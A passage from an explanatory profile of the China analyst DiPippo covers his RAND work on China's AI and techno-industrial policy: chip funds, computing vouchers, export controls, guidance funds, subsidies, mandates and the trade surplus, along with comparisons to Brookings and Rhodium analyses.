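Brookings' *China’s transshipment of goods to the US* (June 2025) takes a much less sceptical view of transshipment. It finds that China's combined trade surplus with 14 other trading partners rose by more than its surplus with the United States fell. Exports to Thailand and Vietnam climbed steeply from early 2025, and it seemed unlikely that local demand for Chinese goods had suddenly risen so much. German exports to Central Asia had jumped in the same way when companies were getting round the controls on Russia. Zongyuan Zoe Liu similarly argued for CFR in October that Southeast Asian markets are too small to absorb the volume, so much of the shift must be rerouting.

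DiPippo knew the Russian pattern well from his work with Palazzi. But Southeast Asia has far more factories and consumers than Kyrgyzstan, so a rise in its imports is less suspicious. The Brookings totals would look the same if the goods had stayed in Thailand, and the commentary acknowledges that its evidence is circumstantial. A product-by-product comparison is better evidence on this point, and I expect DiPippo's lower estimate to be closer to the truth.

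## What did his RAND reports say about China's industrial and AI policy, and where did he go next?

In June 2025, DiPippo co-wrote a RAND paper on how the Chinese government supports artificial intelligence (AI). The lead author was Kyle Chan, a postdoctoral researcher in sociology at Princeton and an adjunct researcher at RAND, according to CSIS's *China's AI Industrial Policy with Kyle Chan*. The other authors were Gregory Smith, Jimmy Goodrich and Konstantin Pilz. It is unclear who wrote which part, so the conclusions belong to all five.

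In *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined how Beijing was supporting its AI industry and whether that support would work. They credited private companies with most of the industry's growth, but thought the state was helping with research, talent, cheap computing and the spread of AI through the economy. They expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

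### Support from chips to applications

The "stack" is the chain of things an AI product depends on. Chips go into data centres, developers use them to train general-purpose models, and other companies build applications on those models. The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and has policies for every layer of the stack.

A central tool of China's chip policy is the Big Fund, a guidance fund for chipmakers and their suppliers. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in its third in 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the first round backed companies along the whole supply chain, including the foundry SMIC and the equipment maker NAURA.

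The state also tries to make computing cheaper. In 2021 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, launched a project to link data centres across the country. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* connects the project to a plan to move more data processing west, where land and electricity cost less. Local governments give AI start-ups vouchers for time in a data centre. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), but Zhejiang, the home province of the AI company DeepSeek, has offered up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

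To support AI model development, local governments have set up research labs such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which also work on industry standards and train researchers. In January 2025, the state set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund to invest in early-stage AI projects. Part of its money comes from the Big Fund's third round (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*). Officials and companies also favour open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to win users from American platforms.

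At the top of the stack, Chinese policymakers are most interested in robotics and industrial automation. This fits the aim Chan (2025) described in *China's AI industrial policy*, his newsletter summary of the paper. He wrote that policymakers care more about an AI industry that raises productivity in factories, hospitals and schools and can withstand American sanctions than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are trying to build AGI.

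Beijing's support for robots and applications is decent evidence for this, since a government that cared only about reaching AGI first would have little reason to put AI in factories now. Its spending on chips and data centres is weaker evidence because it would serve either goal. Beijing could also change its priorities fairly quickly and still use much of the same equipment.

### What export controls did to Chinese AI

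Chan and colleagues thought that US-led controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines were limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. Even massive state support could not easily fix this. Some of the support was also wasteful, because chips often went to companies that used them inefficiently.

The shortage forces companies to choose between better models now and more protection from sanctions later. A developer with a limited supply of American chips and a small team of engineers could train its next model on those chips, or spend the time getting its software to run on Chinese ones. The second choice would help if Washington tightened the controls, but competitors might release better models in the meantime.

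The controls have also given Beijing a reason to develop a Chinese alternative at every layer, much as DiPippo had argued about chips while at Bloomberg. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds a similar effect in the 2026–30 plan, which tries to get more out of China's existing hardware by pooling computing power nationally. So the controls can slow Chinese AI for years while speeding up the growth of its suppliers. Whether they are worth it for Washington depends largely on how long China takes to make competitive chips in large numbers. In June 2025 Chan wrote that China was still far behind the United States in computing capacity.

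### Mapping the whole system

On 11 June 2026 RAND published DiPippo's much longer report on Chinese industrial policy, written with Benjamin Lenain and Jonathon Sine, an adjunct policy analyst who studies state capacity. They use the term techno-industrial policy for China's fusion of industrial policy with science and technology policy. With batteries, for example, the state might pay for laboratory research, invest in a manufacturer, and require public bodies to buy electric buses.

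DiPippo, Sine and Lenain used Chinese policy documents, official statistics and the accounts of 5,377 listed non-financial companies. They also held an expert workshop with CSIS in June 2025. They counted phrases in Chinese academic journals from 2015 to 2025 to see which goals had become more prominent. Self-reliance rose most, followed by technology leadership, while employment and wages came last of 13 goals. Chinese academics often follow the Party's vocabulary, so the counts are a reasonable guide to official priorities, but they don't show where money was spent.

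The report sorts the government's methods into five channels and 18 instruments. The Belt and Road Initiative, which appears in the table, is Beijing's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad.

| Channel | Instruments | Main changes under Xi Jinping |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Subsidies, tax breaks, research support, procurement, talent programmes | Less cash; more tax relief and rules on what public bodies buy |
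| Financial | State equity, credit, capital markets | Many more guidance funds; stock markets for technology companies |
| Real economy | Cheap land and other inputs, industrial parks, trade and foreign investment rules | Discounts aimed more at favoured industries |
| Party and companies | Privileges for state-owned firms, Party influence, support for chosen private firms | More Party units in companies; small state stakes with special rights |
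| Overseas | Belt and Road, overseas finance, industrial parks abroad, technical standards | Smaller projects; more green and digital technology |

A company can benefit from several of these at once, which helps an industry grow quickly but makes it hard to tell which instrument worked or to estimate the total cost. DiPippo and his co-authors did not try to replace *Red Ink*'s estimate of 1.7 percent of GDP, but they suggested that the IMF's higher figure might be too high because it applies listed companies' subsidy rates to unlisted ones. According to a study they cite, listed companies received 30 to 50 percent of all industrial subsidies between 2007 and 2013, so these companies may not be typical.

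### From subsidies to mandates

After Beijing restricted borrowing by property developers in 2020, the developers bought less land, and local governments lost much of the revenue that had paid for subsidies and investment funds. By 2025 China's combined budget deficit was 9 percent of GDP. The central government could still borrow, but local governments had to cut back.

| Type of support | Peak | Latest figure |
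|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies to listed companies | About 240 billion yuan (2022) | About 182 billion yuan (2025) |
| Tax breaks for listed companies | About 367 billion yuan (2022) | About 308 billion yuan (2025) |
| Government procurement | 4.1 percent of GDP (2016) | 2.5 percent of GDP (2024) |

The fall in subsidies is the clearest sign of a change in policy. Subsidies fell by about a quarter in three years, and their share of the companies' revenue fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.29 percent in 2025.

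The tax figures are harder to interpret. DiPippo and his co-authors compared what companies paid with what they would have owed at the standard 25 percent rate. A company that earns 100 million yuan and pays 15 million in tax gets a break of 10 million. If its profits halve and it pays the same rate, the break falls to 5 million without any change in policy. Chinese companies' profits did weaken after 2022, so policy may not explain all of the fall in tax breaks. Procurement began to shrink relative to GDP well before 2021. The official figure also leaves out state-owned companies, which bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times as much as government bodies.

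Instead of handing out cash, Beijing increasingly tells companies and public bodies what to do. Since 2025, Chinese-made goods have had a 20 percent price advantage in bidding for government contracts. If officials take 20 percent off the Chinese price when they compare bids, a Chinese machine at 120,000 yuan counts as 96,000 and beats a foreign one at 100,000. The buyer pays 20,000 yuan more, but nobody records that as a subsidy. Other rules push state-owned companies to try newly developed Chinese equipment. The manufacturer buys insurance in case the equipment fails, and the central government pays most of the premium.

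RAND's report does not settle whether this is more efficient or just moves the cost to someone else. A mandate can help a good new product find its first customers, which a subsidy to its maker may not do. But if a power company has to buy an unreliable turbine, the cost it bears will be hard to find in any public account.

Beijing's programme of paying households to replace old cars, appliances and electronics is one sizeable exception to the move away from spending. Its central funding doubled from 150 billion yuan in 2024 to 300 billion in 2025, with a cut to 250 billion planned for 2026. The 2025 sum is about five times the fall in listed companies' subsidies since 2022. The money goes to buyers, so most of it probably doesn't appear in company accounts. DiPippo and his co-authors call the programme a limited supplement to industrial policy, and much of its purpose is to support consumption.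 Still, the evidence that Beijing gives companies less cash is stronger than the evidence that it spends less on industry overall.

### How guidance funds went wrong

A guidance fund is meant to supplement public money with outside investment. A city provides the initial money and chooses the industries, then professional managers raise the rest and pick the companies. China had fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. Investors had committed over 13 trillion yuan by 2025, though the funds had invested only about half of it.

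DiPippo and his co-authors cite research that the funds increased patent filings and helped start-ups raise money. The Big Fund reported a 125 percent return on its first round of investments between 2014 and 2019. But in 2022 investigators accused senior managers at the fund of embezzling state money and steering billions to favoured companies.

More generally, the funds avoid the risks they were created to take. A company developing difficult technology may need 12 to 15 years to succeed, but a typical fund lasts six or seven. Local officials want results even sooner because their superiors judge them on short-term performance. More than half of local funds have therefore used contracts that make a start-up buy back its shares if it misses a target for revenue or a stock market listing. This makes the investment effectively a loan and leaves the founders with the risk. If a fund pays 20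 million yuan for a stake in a chip company and sales then disappoint, the company has to return the money when it is least able to.

Many local funds must also invest within their own area, even if the best companies are elsewhere. Poorer provinces had few suitable companies, and cities backed the same kinds of chip plants and electric-car projects. When land revenue collapsed, many governments could not deliver the money they had promised. Of 1,849 funds in a study by Yifan Wei, Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia, only 26 percent had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investment.

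Beijing has tried to fix this with new rules. Guidelines from January 2025 discourage officials from judging a fund on one project or one bad year, and excuse managers for losses if they did their work properly. A year later, further rules introduced annual evaluations and lists of approved and forbidden investments. These changes may work against each other, since a manager who expects more inspections has reason to avoid risky start-ups. DiPippo and his co-authors thought it was too early to judge the results, but doubted that tighter oversight alone would be enough.

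### Did the policies work?

In their RAND report, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain cautiously concluded that industrial policy had contributed meaningfully to China's rise in electric cars, batteries, solar panels and drones. In these industries, costs fall as factories produce more, so state money could help companies reach a competitive size sooner. It was less useful for getting resources to the most efficient companies.

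Several studies they cite support the second point. More productive Chinese companies were less likely to receive subsidies, and those that did often showed little or no productivity improvement. IMF economists estimated that industrial policy had lowered China's GDP by up to 2 percent by directing resources to the wrong places.

The policies' results are harder to measure because Beijing often increases support for industries that are already doing well. If a growing battery industry receives subsidies and keeps growing, the subsidies may or may not be the reason. DiPippo and his co-authors also warned that some of the apparent waste may have been useful. When a dozen cities back rival carmakers, most of the money may be lost, but the competition pushes down prices and forces the survivors to improve. Beijing now wants to stop the duplication, but doing so may also weaken the competition.

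### The trade surplus

China exports far more manufactured goods than it imports. This surplus is roughly 10 percent of its GDP, similar to the figures for Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But China's economy is larger than those four combined, so its surplus is much larger relative to the world economy, and other countries have to absorb it.

Germany and Japan have similar surpluses relative to GDP but spend much less on industrial policy by *Red Ink*'s count, which is a reason not to blame China's surplus on industrial policy alone. DiPippo and his co-authors also emphasize the exchange rate. Beijing kept the yuan fairly steady against the dollar while prices rose more slowly in China than abroad, which made Chinese goods cheaper by comparison. After adjusting for inflation, the yuan fell by about 13 percent against the currencies of China's trading partners between 2022 and 2025.

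Chinese officials told the IMF that their exporters succeed mainly because of large-scale production, integrated supply chains and educated workers. DiPippo and his co-authors accepted that a stronger yuan would not remove these advantages, but thought it was the most direct way to reduce the surplus. They did not expect Beijing to choose that option soon.

They also thought that rising exports to Southeast Asia since 2022 were probably due more to Chinese manufacturers moving production there than to local demand. This qualifies DiPippo's 2025 finding that exporters had replaced most of their lost American sales. A Chinese motor used in a washing machine made in Vietnam has a new buyer and is not transshipment, but the washing machine may still end up in America.

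### Rhodium's account

A month before the RAND report, the research firm Rhodium Group published *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), a study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses. In the preface, the Chamber wrote that Beijing was "doubling down" on industrial policy. At first this seems to contradict RAND's finding that subsidies and tax breaks have fallen since 2022.

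The two accounts are mostly compatible because they measure different things. Rhodium Group emphasizes the policies' reach, finding that they affect almost every major sector and its supply chains. A government can intervene in more industries while paying companies less, especially if it relies on mandates. DiPippo and his co-authors also described deeper intervention, with more Party control over companies.

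The difference in emphasis matters more for what other governments should do. Rhodium Group stresses that Chinese policy is making foreign countries more dependent on Chinese supply chains, a dependence that a stronger yuan would reduce only slowly. A country that gets nearly all its magnets from China would still need another supplier if Chinese magnets became 15 percent more expensive. The exchange rate matters more for ordinary manufactured goods, because buyers already have alternatives.

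### The move to Eurasia Group

DiPippo had left RAND by the time the June report came out. Its author notes use the past tense for his post there and the present tense for Sine and Lenain. The main research ended in autumn 2025, but the authors added developments up to June 2026.

Eurasia Group lists him on its website, but it is unclear what his exact title is, when he started, or whether he has published anything under its name. Political-risk consultancies write mostly for paying clients, so much of his new work may be as hard for outsiders to access as his work at Bloomberg.
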